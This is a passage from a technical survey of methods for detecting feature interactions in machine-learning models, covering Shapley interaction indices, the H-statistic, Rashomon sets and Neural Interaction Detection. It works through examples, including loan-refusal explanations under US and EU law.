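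A careless formula can also make the opposite error and produce interactions for additive functions. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) gives an example with two normal features of mean 0 and variance 1. If F = x₁ + x₂ and the correlation is 0.5, the average output at a given x₁ is 1.5x₁, because x₂ is on average half of x₁. Likewise, the average output at a given x₂ is 1.5x₂. Subtracting both "main effects" from F leaves −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. The formula counts this remainder as an interaction, although its four-point contrast is zero everywhere.

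*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) traces such differences to how a method fills in the features it leaves out. A baseline method sets them to fixed reference values, a marginal method averages over their overall distribution, and a conditional method averages over the values that occur alongside the known features. Only the conditional method produces the false interaction above, but the marginal method has to evaluate the network on combinations that rarely occur, such as a loan of 500 thousand to someone who earns 20 thousand. Hierarchical orthogonality avoids both problems, because it assigns a term to a set of features only if smaller sets are not enough, and it does not use such combinations. However, *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD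 Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) calls estimating the resulting decomposition from data "notoriously difficult" and solves the problem only for tree ensembles.

### Three meanings of "feature interactions"

So far the function has been given, but an analyst may be interested in more than one. A bank's auditor wants to know which features the trained network combines, while a doctor may want to know which risk factors combine in patients, whatever the network does. The doctor's function is the conditional mean, the average outcome among all cases with the same feature values. Bénard expects an accurate model's split to approximate that of the conditional mean, which is reasonable for large interactions. But a model can miss a small interaction and lose little accuracy. At m = 3, a model of ab with no interaction still captures 95 percent of the variance.

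*Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* (2023) reports an extreme case. Li, Wang and colleagues trained an MLP on data from a known formula with 40 features. The network predicted accurately, but a method that detects interactions from its weights achieved an AUC of only 0.56, meaning it ranked a true pair above a false one 56 percent of the time. Flaws in the detection method may partly explain the low score. But the formula also includes an AND of twenty features, which supplies 190 of the 193 interacting pairs. If each feature is equally likely to take either of its two values, this AND is true in about one in a million rows. A network can predict almost perfectly without learning it, so most pairs in the "true" map have almost no effect in the data.

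Comparing how well different sets of features predict the outcome does not reliably reveal the interactions in the conditional mean either. König and colleagues construct two cases with normally distributed features of variance 1. In one, Y = X₁ + X₂ and the features are independent. In the other, Y = X₁ + X₂ + √6 X₁X₂ and their correlation is 0.5. In both cases, each feature alone explains half the variance of Y and the two together explain all of it. The interaction in the second formula accounts for about 26 percent of the variance, but the overlap between the correlated features exactly cancels its contribution.

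Other researchers, such as Ren and colleagues, use "interaction" for statistical dependence. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) tests learned feature graphs against known ones. Its interactions are the edges of a dependence graph over the features and the target, in which two variables have no edge between them if they are independent once all the others are known.

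In the model Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, with X₁ and X₂ independent, the features do not interact, because the function is additive. But once Y is known, each feature carries information about the other. If the noise is small and Y is 10, X₁ = 7 implies that X₂ is close to 3. When the features and the noise are normal with equal variances, the correlation between X₁ and X₂ at a fixed Y is −0.5. The dependence graph therefore joins them. Leaving the target out of the graph removes this edge, but it also removes the edge between features that do interact.

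| How Y arises | Do X₁ and X₂ interact? | Edge if the graph includes Y | Edge if the graph leaves out Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ + X₂ + noise, features independent | No | Yes | No |
| X₁X₂ + noise, features independent | Yes | Yes | No |
| X₁ + noise, features correlated | No | Yes | Yes |

The sum and the product have the same edges in both graphs, so neither graph can be used to distinguish an additive function from an interaction. A method could recover either the dependence graph or the interaction map perfectly and still get the other wrong.

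### Equally accurate models with different interactions

Even after an analyst has settled on a definition and a data distribution, another equally accurate network may have different interactions. If many models fit the data well, it is unclear which one to interpret. The statistician Leo Breiman called this kind of ambiguity the Rashomon effect, after a film whose witnesses contradict one another. He suggested combining the models into one. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) objects that many different combinations may also fit the data equally well.

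A Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose error is within a tolerance ε of the best. Nobody can list all of these models for a realistic network. Even decision trees of depth four on ten yes-or-no features have more than 9 × 10²⁰ candidates, according to *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024). Researchers therefore study samples, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls empirical Rashomon sets because they include only models that a particular training procedure can reach.

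Li, Wang and colleagues searched for models that use different interactions to predict reoffending among 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The models used six features: age, race, gender, prior offences, juvenile crime and current charge. The researchers trained an MLP as a reference and created variants by multiplying its inputs by adjustable factors. A greedy search moved one factor at a time up or down from 1 until the error exceeded the reference model's by more than ε = 0.05. For each pair of features, they measured how much the error rose when they replaced both with random values, then subtracted the rises from replacing each one alone.

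For comparison, they also sampled models by perturbing the reference network's weights and by retraining it from different random starting weights. The table gives the lowest and highest scores for four of the fifteen pairs, multiplied by 1,000.

| Pair | Greedy search | Perturbed weights | Different starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and current charge | −13.62 to 3.71 | −0.35 to 0.21 | −0.020 to 0.016 |
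| Race and prior offences | −1.51 to 6.73 | −0.29 to 0.23 | −0.012 to 0.018 |
| Prior offences and juvenile crime | −6.80 to 2.59 | −0.19 to 0.22 | −0.021 to 0.019 |
| Age and race | −0.89 to 2.07 | −0.26 to 0.11 | −0.008 to 0.006 |

For all fifteen pairs, the greedy search found models within the tolerance with positive scores and others with negative scores. Its ranges were about 80 to 480 times as wide as those from networks retrained from different starting weights. The retrained networks all had scores very close to zero, so an analyst who trained a few of them might take their similar scores for a property of the data. Li, Wang and colleagues also found that interactions can substitute for one another. A model that relied less on the interaction between prior offences and juvenile crime could compensate through the interaction of either feature with the current charge.

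These ranges probably overstate the disagreement among models that someone would use. The error tolerance of 0.05 is more than three times the largest score in the study, so the search could change an interaction a great deal while keeping the error within that limit. The variants are also rescaled copies of one network, chosen to make the range wide, and no one would normally train them.

The score also mixes interaction with correlation. A perfect model of y = x₁ + x₂ contains no interaction, but with squared error and independent random replacements, its score is twice the covariance of the two features. Some of the variation among the defendants' scores may therefore come from different weights on correlated features, such as age and prior offences, rather than from different interactions.

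## What do per-feature scores leave out, and what do interaction scores add?

An analyst can also explain a network by changing its inputs and recording how the output changes. This works equally well for MLPs, foundation models and boosted trees, and it doesn't rely on the weights, which are arbitrary. Most such explanations give each feature a single score per prediction, called its Shapley value. These scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference output, so the effect of any interaction has to be included in the scores of individual features.

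### The same scores for a product and a sum

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among cooperating players. Here the players are features. In the simplest version, the analyst picks a baseline, which is a reference row such as a typical applicant. For any set S of features, v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

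φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The weight is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore switches the features from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every order, and averages the change that i makes. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, list the four properties that only this formula satisfies. The scores add up to the total change in output, interchangeable features score the same, a feature that never changes the output scores 0, and the scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sums of their scores.

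For ab + c at a = 2, b = 3 and c = 1, with a baseline of 0, the six orders give these changes:

| Order | Change from a | Change from b | Change from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| b, a, c | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| b, c, a | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| c, b, a | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The function 1.5a + b + c has the same Shapley values at this point, 3, 3 and 1, because a adds 3, b adds 3 and c adds 1 in every order. In the product, a adds 0 or 6 depending on whether b is already in place, but its Shapley value gives only the average, 3. More computation would not distinguish the two functions, because both sets of scores are already exact. For any model, row and baseline, some additive function has the same scores.

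If a feature's score varies among rows where the feature has the same value, the feature interacts with at least one other, but the scores don't show which. For example, with a baseline of 0, the score of a in ab + c is ab/2, so two rows with a = 2 get different scores for a if b differs. In an additive function, they would get the same score. An applicant who asks why a lender refused a loan sees only one row's scores, which can't show this variation.

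### Reasons for a refused loan

Suppose a network's risk score is ReLU(loan − 0.3 × income), with both amounts in thousands, and the lender refuses applicants who score above 1. An applicant who earns 42 and asks for 15 scores 2.4. Relative to a baseline applicant who earns 60 and asks for 10, the Shapley values for loan and income are 1.2 each. The lender could report these as two reasons of equal weight, a large loan and a low income.

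An additive network could also reach 2.4 by adding 1.2 for the loan and 1.2 for income. Under that network, an applicant who asked for only 10 would still score 1.2 and be refused. Under the actual network, either asking for 10 or earning 60 would bring the score down to 0. So the same list of reasons fits an applicant who has to change both the loan and income and one who has to change only one of them.

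US law allows such a list. Under Regulation B, issued by the CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender may simply give "length of residence" as a reason.

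These rules don't prevent a lender from naming a combination. The regulation's sample refusal forms, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002* (last checked for updates in August 2026), include the reason "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". That describes the interaction in the example better than two separate reasons would.

EU law requires more. The main ruling on credit scores is *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22, from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the company responsible must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand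 which of their data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula does not meet this duty. The court suggested that it may be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

For the loan applicant, that could mean explaining that a loan of 10 or an income of 60 would have led to approval. A list of Shapley values identifies the data that mattered, but doesn't show which changes to the data would have changed the decision.

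### Four scores for a pair

Interaction scores also give a number to each pair of features. Four of the best-known scores average the four-point contrast, or its counterpart in calculus, in different ways.

Friedman's H-statistic, from *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, describes a whole dataset. It uses partial dependence: PD(a) is the average output when the analyst sets one feature to the value a in every row and leaves the other features as they are. PD(a, b) does the same for two features. After shifting each function to have mean zero, the score is

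H² = Σ [PD(a, b) − PD(a) − PD(b)]² / Σ PD(a, b)²

where the sums run over the rows. It is the share of the pair's joint effect that the two separate effects fail to reproduce. If a is 0 or 2 and b is 0 or 3, with all four combinations equally common, the centred PD(a, b) for ab + c is 4.5 at (2, 3) and −1.5 elsewhere. The numerator comes to 9 and the denominator to 27, so H² = 1/3. For 1.5a + b + c it is 0. Because H² compares the interaction only with the pair's own joint effect, it can be high for a pair that hardly matters. In 100c + 0.01ab, with independent features of mean zero, a and b score the maximum of 1.

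The Shapley interaction index applies to one prediction. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, define a whole family of such indices. They measure the contrast for a pair with different sets T of the other features at their actual values, then take a weighted average:

φᵢⱼ = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)]

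In ab + c, the only other feature is c, so T is either empty or {c}, each with weight 1/2. The contrast is 6 without c and 7 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 6 with it, so the index is 6. In 1.5a + b + c, the index is 0. SHAP interaction values, a common way to display the result, assign half of the 6 to each ordering of the pair, (a, b) and (b, a). Subtracting these shares from the Shapley values of 3, 3 and 1 leaves main effects of 0, 0 and 1, a structure that the Shapley values alone do not show.

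Averaging over sets can also hide an interaction. In the function ab(1 − 2c), with all three features equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, the contrast for a and b is 1 without c and −1 with it. These average to an index of 0, even though a and b interact in both cases.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee's Integrated Hessians method replaces the contrast with the mixed partial derivative. It follows the straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual row x:

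Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

In ab + c, the mixed derivative for a and b is 1 everywhere, and the double integral of αβ is 1/4, so Γ = 6 × 1/4 = 1.5. The method counts each pair in both orders, for a total of 3. It assigns the other 3 of the product's output of 6 to a and b as separate effects of 1.5 each. The method needs a smooth function. In a ReLU network, the mixed derivative is 0 almost everywhere, because the network is linear between the points where units switch on or off. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth approximation before computing the scores.

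Archipelago, the method in *How does this interaction affect me?*, measures the contrast only twice, once with all other features at their actual values and once with all of them at baseline. It divides each contrast by the sizes of the two changes, squares the results and averages them. In ab + c, both contrasts are 6 and the changes are 2 and 3, so the score is (6/6)² = 1. Squaring prevents the cancellation in ab(1 − 2c), so the score there is also 1. But two settings may not be enough. In abc(1 − d), with every feature at 1 and a baseline of 0, a and b interact only when c is present and d is not. Archipelago doesn't test that setting, so it gives the pair a score of 0, while the Shapley interaction index is 1/6.

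| Score for a and b | ab + c | 1.5a + b + c |
|---|---|---|
| H² | 1/3 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 6 | 0 |
| Integrated Hessians, both orders | 3 | 0 |
| Archipelago | 1 | 0 |

All four scores distinguish the product from the sum. Their sizes are not comparable, so an analyst who wants to drop weak interactions needs a different threshold for each score.

Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs into groups and scores each group by how much the output changes when only that group's features change from their baseline values. For ab + c, the group {a, b} gets 6 and c gets 1. For the refused applicant, loan and income together get 2.4. But if a and c each interact with b and not with each other, the merged group {a, b, c} no longer shows that a and c do not interact. In a dense network, where nearly all pairs interact a little, the analyst has to discard weak pairs before merging,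 or all the features end up in one group.

### The cost of asking a model many questions

An exact Shapley value or interaction index needs the model's output for every subset of features. With 20 features, that is 1,048,576 outputs for one prediction and one baseline. Archipelago needs 422, because each of its two settings uses one output for the starting row, 20 with one feature switched and 190 with two switched. The H-statistic doesn't need every subset, but it averages over the data at every point. On a table of 1,000 rows, computing it in full for all pairs of 20 features takes about 210 million outputs.

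The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of an interaction. In the loan example, the contrast between loan and income was 2.4. If the baseline applicant earns 30 instead of 60, the four outputs are 2.4 with both new values, 6 with only the new loan, 0 with only the new income and 1 with neither. The contrast is then 2.4 − 6 − 0 + 1 = −2.6. The network and the applicant are the same, but the interaction now appears to lower the risk. Averaging over many baseline rows makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but it multiplies the computation and makes the score depend on the data distribution.

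Switching features to a baseline and marginal averaging both create unrealistic rows, where the output reflects how the network extrapolates. Conditional Shapley values avoid such rows, but the analyst has to estimate a separate conditional average for each set of features.

Olsen and Christensen use TabPFN for this. For each set of features, they give it the training rows with only those features and have it predict the original model's output. This is practical for hundreds of sets because TabPFN needs no retraining. They tested it on five real datasets and on simulated data with eight features, where they could compute the true values. TabPFN was the most accurate method in most cases and only slightly behind the best in the rest. Methods that assume normally distributed data did better on the simulated data, which fit that assumption.

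But conditional scores can give nonzero scores to features the model ignores. Suppose F = x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5. If we know only x₂, the expected output changes from 0 to 0.5x₂, so x₂ has a Shapley value of 0.25x₂. A US lender that took its reasons from such scores could cite a factor its model never used, contrary to the CFPB's interpretation.

### Faster estimates in 2026

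Analysts usually estimate Shapley values by sampling. The popular KernelSHAP method computes the model's output for a sample of feature sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. Each regression input is 1 if a feature has its actual value and 0 otherwise. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds products of these inputs. For ab + c, the regression correctly finds a coefficient of 6 for "a and b both present", 1 for "c present" and 0 for the rest. PolySHAP then splits each interaction equally among its features, which gives the familiar 3, 3 and 1 but discards the interaction. An analyst who wants the interactions can skip this last step and use the regression coefficients, which are an established interaction index called Faith-SHAP.

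Fumagalli and colleagues compared the estimates on 15 prediction problems with 8 to 101 features, explaining 30 cases in each. Adding interactions made the Shapley values more accurate when there were enough samples to fit the extra coefficients. With 60 or more features, they could include only a small share of the three-feature interactions, and the gains were modest. They also proved that KernelSHAP gives exactly the same Shapley values as PolySHAP with all pairs if every sampled set is sampled together with its complement, the set of all the other features. This explains why this widely used sampling method works so well, and it means a program can account for all pairwise interactions in its estimates without listing them.

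Thies and colleagues estimate interaction scores with ProxySHAP, a method that trains boosted trees to predict the network's output from the same kind of 0-or-1 inputs. Interactions in a tree are easy to compute because two features can have a nonzero score only if some path from the root to a leaf splits on both. ProxySHAP computes the trees' interaction scores exactly. It can then estimate what the trees missed from the differences between their predictions and the sampled outputs.

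This correction does not always help. The bound on its variance grows with the number of features for pairs and with the square of that number for trios, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features or very large samples. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the best earlier estimators, often by orders of magnitude, and it scaled beyond 1,000 features. Many of the tabular models it explained were boosted trees, which may favour an estimator that also uses them, but it was also more accurate on TabPFN and other networks. These errors measure distance from the exact index, so an estimator with no error would still give 0 to the pair a and b in ab(1 − 2c).

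*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) introduces ShapPFN, a foundation model that computes per-feature scores as part of its prediction. Its output is a base value plus one contribution for each feature. Training penalises the usual prediction error and also any gap between the summed contributions of a random set of features and the average output when the other features take values from random rows. On 14 datasets with few features, computing the scores took an average of 0.06 seconds, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP, and the two sets of scores agreed closely (R² = 0.96). The extra training did not reduce accuracy compared with a similar small model, though the full-size TabPFN v2 predicted better.

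ShapPFN adds up one contribution per feature, but its output isn't additive in the features. Attention mixes the features before the model computes their contributions, so the contribution of a can depend on b. For ab + c, the contributions of a, b and c could be ab/2, ab/2 and c, which add up to the correct output in every row but don't show that a and b interact.

*Beyond feature attribution* (Oh, 2026) proposes localized case-based feature importance (CBFI) to separate main effects from interactions in single predictions. The method replaces a feature's value with values from randomly chosen rows, usually 100 times, and the average drop in output is the feature's main effect, G1. The interaction between two features, G4, is the average drop from replacing both, minus their main effects.

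Oh tested the method on data from y = x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄ plus noise and divided each method's score for the interacting features by its score for the additive ones. The ratio was 1,952.7 for localized CBFI, 41.9 for SHAP interaction values and 13.9 for the H-statistic. All three methods identified the interaction, so these ratios exaggerate the difference between them and mostly reflect how close to zero each one scored the additive features. Localized CBFI gave those features a score of 0.0006, and a score of 0.0012 would have halved its ratio.

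The formulas also do not match Oh's interpretation of them. In ab + c, with 0 as the replacement value, removing a, b, or both lowers the output by 6. G1 is therefore 6 for each feature, although neither has any effect alone. G4 is 6 − 12 = −6, which is the four-point contrast with its sign reversed. Oh interprets a negative G4 as one feature suppressing the other, so a product of positive numbers would count as suppression. For XOR, the formulas give G1 and G4 the same size in every row, but Oh reports a G1 below 0.01 and a dominant G4. The software or the averaging must therefore differ from the published formulas, so the results do not show how well the formulas work.

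### Finding the variables without finding the map

A more modest goal is to find which features take part in any interaction at all. Even this is ambiguous when features are correlated. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, give an example with Y = ZW + noise, where Z and W are independent and standard normal. The table also contains a proxy, Q, which has a correlation of ρ with Z but plays no part in the formula. They measure a feature's importance by how much of the variance of Y it helps to predict. With ρ = 0.9, the importance of each feature is as follows:

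| Feature | In the formula? | Alone | Added to the other two | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Yes | 0 | 0.19 | 0.230 |
| W | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0.635 |
| Q | No | 0 | 0 | 0.135 |

No feature predicts anything alone, because the effect of each depends on the sign of another. Q adds nothing once Z is known, but it can stand in for Z when Z is missing, so its Shapley value is ρ²/6. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen point out that this credit correctly describes what Q can contribute to a prediction.

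For an interaction map, however, the same reasoning creates a false edge between W and Q. Applying the Shapley interaction index to these explained variances gives that pair 0.405, compared with 0.595 for the true pair, Z and W. Switching features to a baseline in a perfect model of ZW would instead give 0 for every pair that includes Q.

In November 2026, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen reported how well models recover the importance of features in simulated data. They compared two foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees and the elastic net, a linear model. In one set of tests, the outcome depended only on an interaction, the average of two features multiplied by a third. Of the seven other features, one was a proxy for that third feature and six were irrelevant. The researchers varied the number of rows and the correlations across six settings, and generated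 50 datasets for each.

They scored the features with SAGE, which computes Shapley values for the reduction in prediction error over a whole dataset. They then selected the top-scoring features, taking as many as there were truly active features. Because the two counts are equal, the F1 score, a common measure of correct selection, is the share of selected features that are active.

| Model | F1 on interaction-only data |
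|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.956 |
| CatBoost | 0.953 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.948 |
| LightGBM | 0.923 |
| XGBoost | 0.889 |
| Elastic net | 0.362 |

Random guessing would score about 0.37, so the elastic net learned nothing useful, while the other models found nearly all the active features. But "active" here includes the proxy whenever it is correlated with the third feature. Another method refits the model without each feature in turn and counts only features in the formula as active. Its F1 was 0.79 to 0.83 for the foundation models and boosted trees, in tests that also included tables of 50 features. With 1,000 rows, 50 features and correlations of 0.9, F1 fell to 0.67 for TabPFN-3 and 0.57 for TabICLv2, while the boosted trees averaged 0.75.

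Even a perfect F1 score would not show which features interact. In the ten-feature tests, the two averaged features each interact with the third but not with each other, and a list of the three active features does not show this. The 50-feature tests have five products of two factors each. Someone who knew all ten factors, and that they multiply in pairs, would still have 945 possible pairings to choose from.

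## Can interactions be detected from a trained network's weights?

Reading interactions from a network's weights would require no predictions, whereas computing interaction scores from its outputs can take thousands or millions. The best-known method that uses the weights is Neural Interaction Detection (NID), which Tsang and colleagues introduced in 2017. Features can interact only if they feed a common hidden unit. In a dense network all features do, so NID ranks sets of features by how strongly they feed the same units.

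### How Neural Interaction Detection works

Tsang and colleagues first train an MLP with an L1 penalty, which adds a small multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the prediction error. The penalty shrinks weights that contribute little to accuracy towards zero, so each unit has fewer strong inputs.

NID then estimates how much each unit in the first hidden layer influences the output. It takes the absolute values of all later weights and multiplies the matrices:

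z = |w| × |W_L| × … × |W₂|

Here w holds the output weights, W₂ the weights between the first and second hidden layers, and W_L the weights into the last hidden layer. Suppose a first-layer unit feeds two second-layer units with weights 0.5 and −1, and those two units have output weights of 2 and 1. Taking absolute values, the first-layer unit's influence is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. Tsang and colleagues prove that raising a unit's value by 1 cannot change the output by more than the unit's influence.

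The strength of a set of features S at one unit is the unit's influence times the smallest absolute input weight in the set. NID adds this up over all first-layer units:

strength(S) = Σᵢ zᵢ × min |Wᵢⱼ|, with j running over the features in S

The minimum is correctly zero if the unit ignores any member of the set. Tsang and colleagues compared the minimum with five other ways of combining the weights, including the maximum and the ordinary average, and the minimum recovered the most true interactions. There is also a mathematical reason to use the minimum. For a ReLU unit with no constant and two features between −1 and 1, the product term in the best quadratic approximation always has a coefficient of 0.6 to 0.75 times the smaller weight.

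Take a network with two hidden units:

F = 2 ReLU(3a + 2b + 0.1c) − ReLU(b + 1.5c)

The influences are 2 and 1, because NID ignores the minus sign.

| Set | First unit | Second unit | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 4 |
| b, c | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.2 |
| a, c | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 |
| a, b, c | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 |

NID can score every pair this way, but there are too many larger sets to score them all. To rank sets of all sizes, it uses a greedy shortcut. For each unit, it considers only the two most heavily weighted features, the top three, and so on. In the example, the first unit yields the candidates {a, b} and {a, b, c}, and the second yields {b, c} and {a, b, c}. The pair {b, c} then scores 1 instead of 1.2, because it is not one of the first unit's candidates. With 140 units and 30 features, there are at most 4,060 candidates,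 compared with more than a billion possible sets.

To choose a cutoff for the ranking, Tsang and colleagues fit an additive model with one small network for each feature and one for each of the top K interactions. They raise K until the model predicts held-out rows as well as the original network. For California house prices, two interactions closed 99 percent of the gap between a model with only main effects and the full network, and the top-ranked one was between longitude and latitude. On a letter-recognition dataset, the procedure returned a single interaction among all 16 features. A model with that interaction is as unrestricted as the original network, so the result explains very little.

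### Results on ten known functions

Tsang and colleagues tested NID on ten formulas with ten features each. They generated 30,000 rows per formula and used a third for training. If a formula contained an interaction among three or more features, every pair within it counted as a true pair. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a method scores a true pair above a false one, for five of the formulas and the average over all ten.

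| Function | Additive Groves | NID, plain MLP | NID, MLP with single-feature networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₂ | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| F₄ | 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.996 |
| F₅ | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| F₆ | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| F₇ | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Average of all ten | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Additive Groves, the tree-based method of Sorokina and colleagues, was the strongest competitor. Two-way ANOVA, a classical test for product terms in a linear model, averaged 0.72. NID's lead over Additive Groves depends heavily on one function, F₅. Without it, NID averages about 0.91 and Additive Groves about 0.90. NID was also orders of magnitude faster.

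For the last column, Tsang and colleagues added a small network for each feature to model main effects. They summed the outputs of all the networks and applied the L1 penalty only to the main MLP, which is the part NID analyzes. This helped on F₂ and F₄, where the plain MLP had modelled main effects as spurious interactions.

The single-feature networks made detection worse on F₆ because they absorbed a real interaction. F₆ contains the term √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²). When one of these features is close to −1 or 1, the term is close to 0.5 + x₈²/2 + x₉²/2 + x₁₀²/2, which is a sum of single-feature functions. For example, at x₈ = x₉ = 0.5 and x₁₀ = 1, the root is 1.22 and the approximation is 1.25. The single-feature networks learned these three parabolas, which left little of the interaction for NID to find in the main MLP.

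This benchmark counts a pair as true however weakly its features interact, so some errors matter less than others. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, measured the strength of the interactions in the 104 true pairs in their version of the ten functions. For 40 pairs, the interaction was smaller than 2 percent of the function's standard deviation, and in two of those 40, the features did not interact at all over the range of the data.

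A method can also have a high AUC and still rank many false pairs above true ones. In a test with 1,000 features, 950 true pairs and 498,550 false pairs, NID reached an AUC of 0.984. On average, a true pair had about 8,000 false pairs ranked above it.

Interactions among three or more features were harder to detect than pairs. For x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, NID often ranked the pairs perfectly, but the greedy version tended to report one three-way interaction instead. In a harder test with 200 features and interactions of up to five features, it found only 19 to 30 percent of the true interactions of each size.

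### How the weights can mislead

The cancelling network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) equals x₁ + x₂, so it has no interaction. NID nevertheless assigns the pair a strength of 2, because each unit has an influence of 1 and a minimum weight of 1. It misses the cancellation because it takes absolute values, which discards the signs. If the second unit is 2 percent weaker, its score is still 1.98, although the remaining interaction is only a fiftieth of the one in the first unit.

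Sparse training makes this network less likely, but an L1 penalty alone does not make the features separate. The cancelling pair has absolute weights that sum to 6. The equivalent network with four units, none of which mixes the features, has a sum of 8, so the penalty favours the mixed version. If both features lie between −1 and 1, the cheapest of the three options is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) − 2

which also equals x₁ + x₂ and has a sum of only 3, not counting constants. The penalty would therefore remove the cancelling unit, yet NID would still report a strength of 1. Single-feature networks work better here. Since the penalty does not apply to them, moving both main effects there lowers its cost to zero.

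The last example also shows the effect of ignoring the constants. For features that are 0 or 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is additive and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes AND, but NID gives both a strength of 1. NID does not account for whether a unit ever switches on or off within the data. The strength also depends on the units of measurement. Recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars makes its weights a thousand times smaller, so an analyst has to put the features on a common scale before training.

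NID can also miss interactions because it searches only the first hidden layer. Suppose one first-layer unit computes ReLU(x₁), another computes ReLU(x₂), and a second-layer unit subtracts 1 from their sum and applies ReLU. If both features are 0 or 1, the output is x₁ AND x₂. NID gives the pair a strength of 0 because no first-layer unit has nonzero weights on both features. Tsang and colleagues justify the restriction by its speed and by their test results suggesting that trained networks seldom compute such functions this way.

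### Later tests of weight-based detection

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, tried to use the connections in all layers. Their method, Persistence Interaction Detection (PID), starts with no connections and adds them from the largest absolute weight to the smallest. A set of features appears when the added connections link it to a unit and that unit to the output. It disappears when another feature is connected to the same unit. The set's strength is the difference between the weights at which it appears and disappears, divided by the network's largest weight. In the two-unit example, {a, b} appears at 2 and disappears at 0.1, so its strength is 1.9/3 = 0.63. The strength of {b, c} is 1/3.

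Liu and colleagues reran the ten-function test and applied both methods to the same plain MLPs. PID averaged 0.957 and NID 0.951. NID had averaged 0.92 on the networks Tsang and colleagues trained, so its results differed much more between the two studies than the two methods differed on the same networks. Both methods were sensitive to the strength of the penalty but not to the network's architecture. The type of penalty seems to matter less, since Tsang and colleagues tried six, tuned each one, and obtained averages between 0.93 and 0.95.

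PID's interaction strengths can also change when F does not, a weakness that NID avoids. In the example, doubling the first unit's incoming weights and halving its output weight leaves F and NID's strengths unchanged. But PID's strength for {a, b} drops to 0.13 and its strength for {b, c} drops to 0.17, which reverses their order.

Gao and Sun reported a less favourable result for NID in November 2026. They compared three scores on the same trained networks, using the ten functions and two others, and measured the share of true pairs in each score's top 15.

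| Score | What it uses | True pairs in the top 15 |
|---|---|---|
| LENS | Outputs | 0.95 |
| Integrated Hessians | Derivatives | 0.94 |
| NID | Weights | 0.67 |

Gao and Sun's own method, LENS, subtracts the main effects from a pair's partial dependence and scores the pair by the size of what remains. The results for LENS and Integrated Hessians show that the networks had learned nearly all the interactions, so most of NID's misses came from how it infers interactions from the weights. The networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and training tuned for sparsity might have helped NID. NID's speed also matters less than it did in 2017. LENS tested all 1,225 pairs of 50 features in about four minutes on one graphics processor, including the time to train two models.

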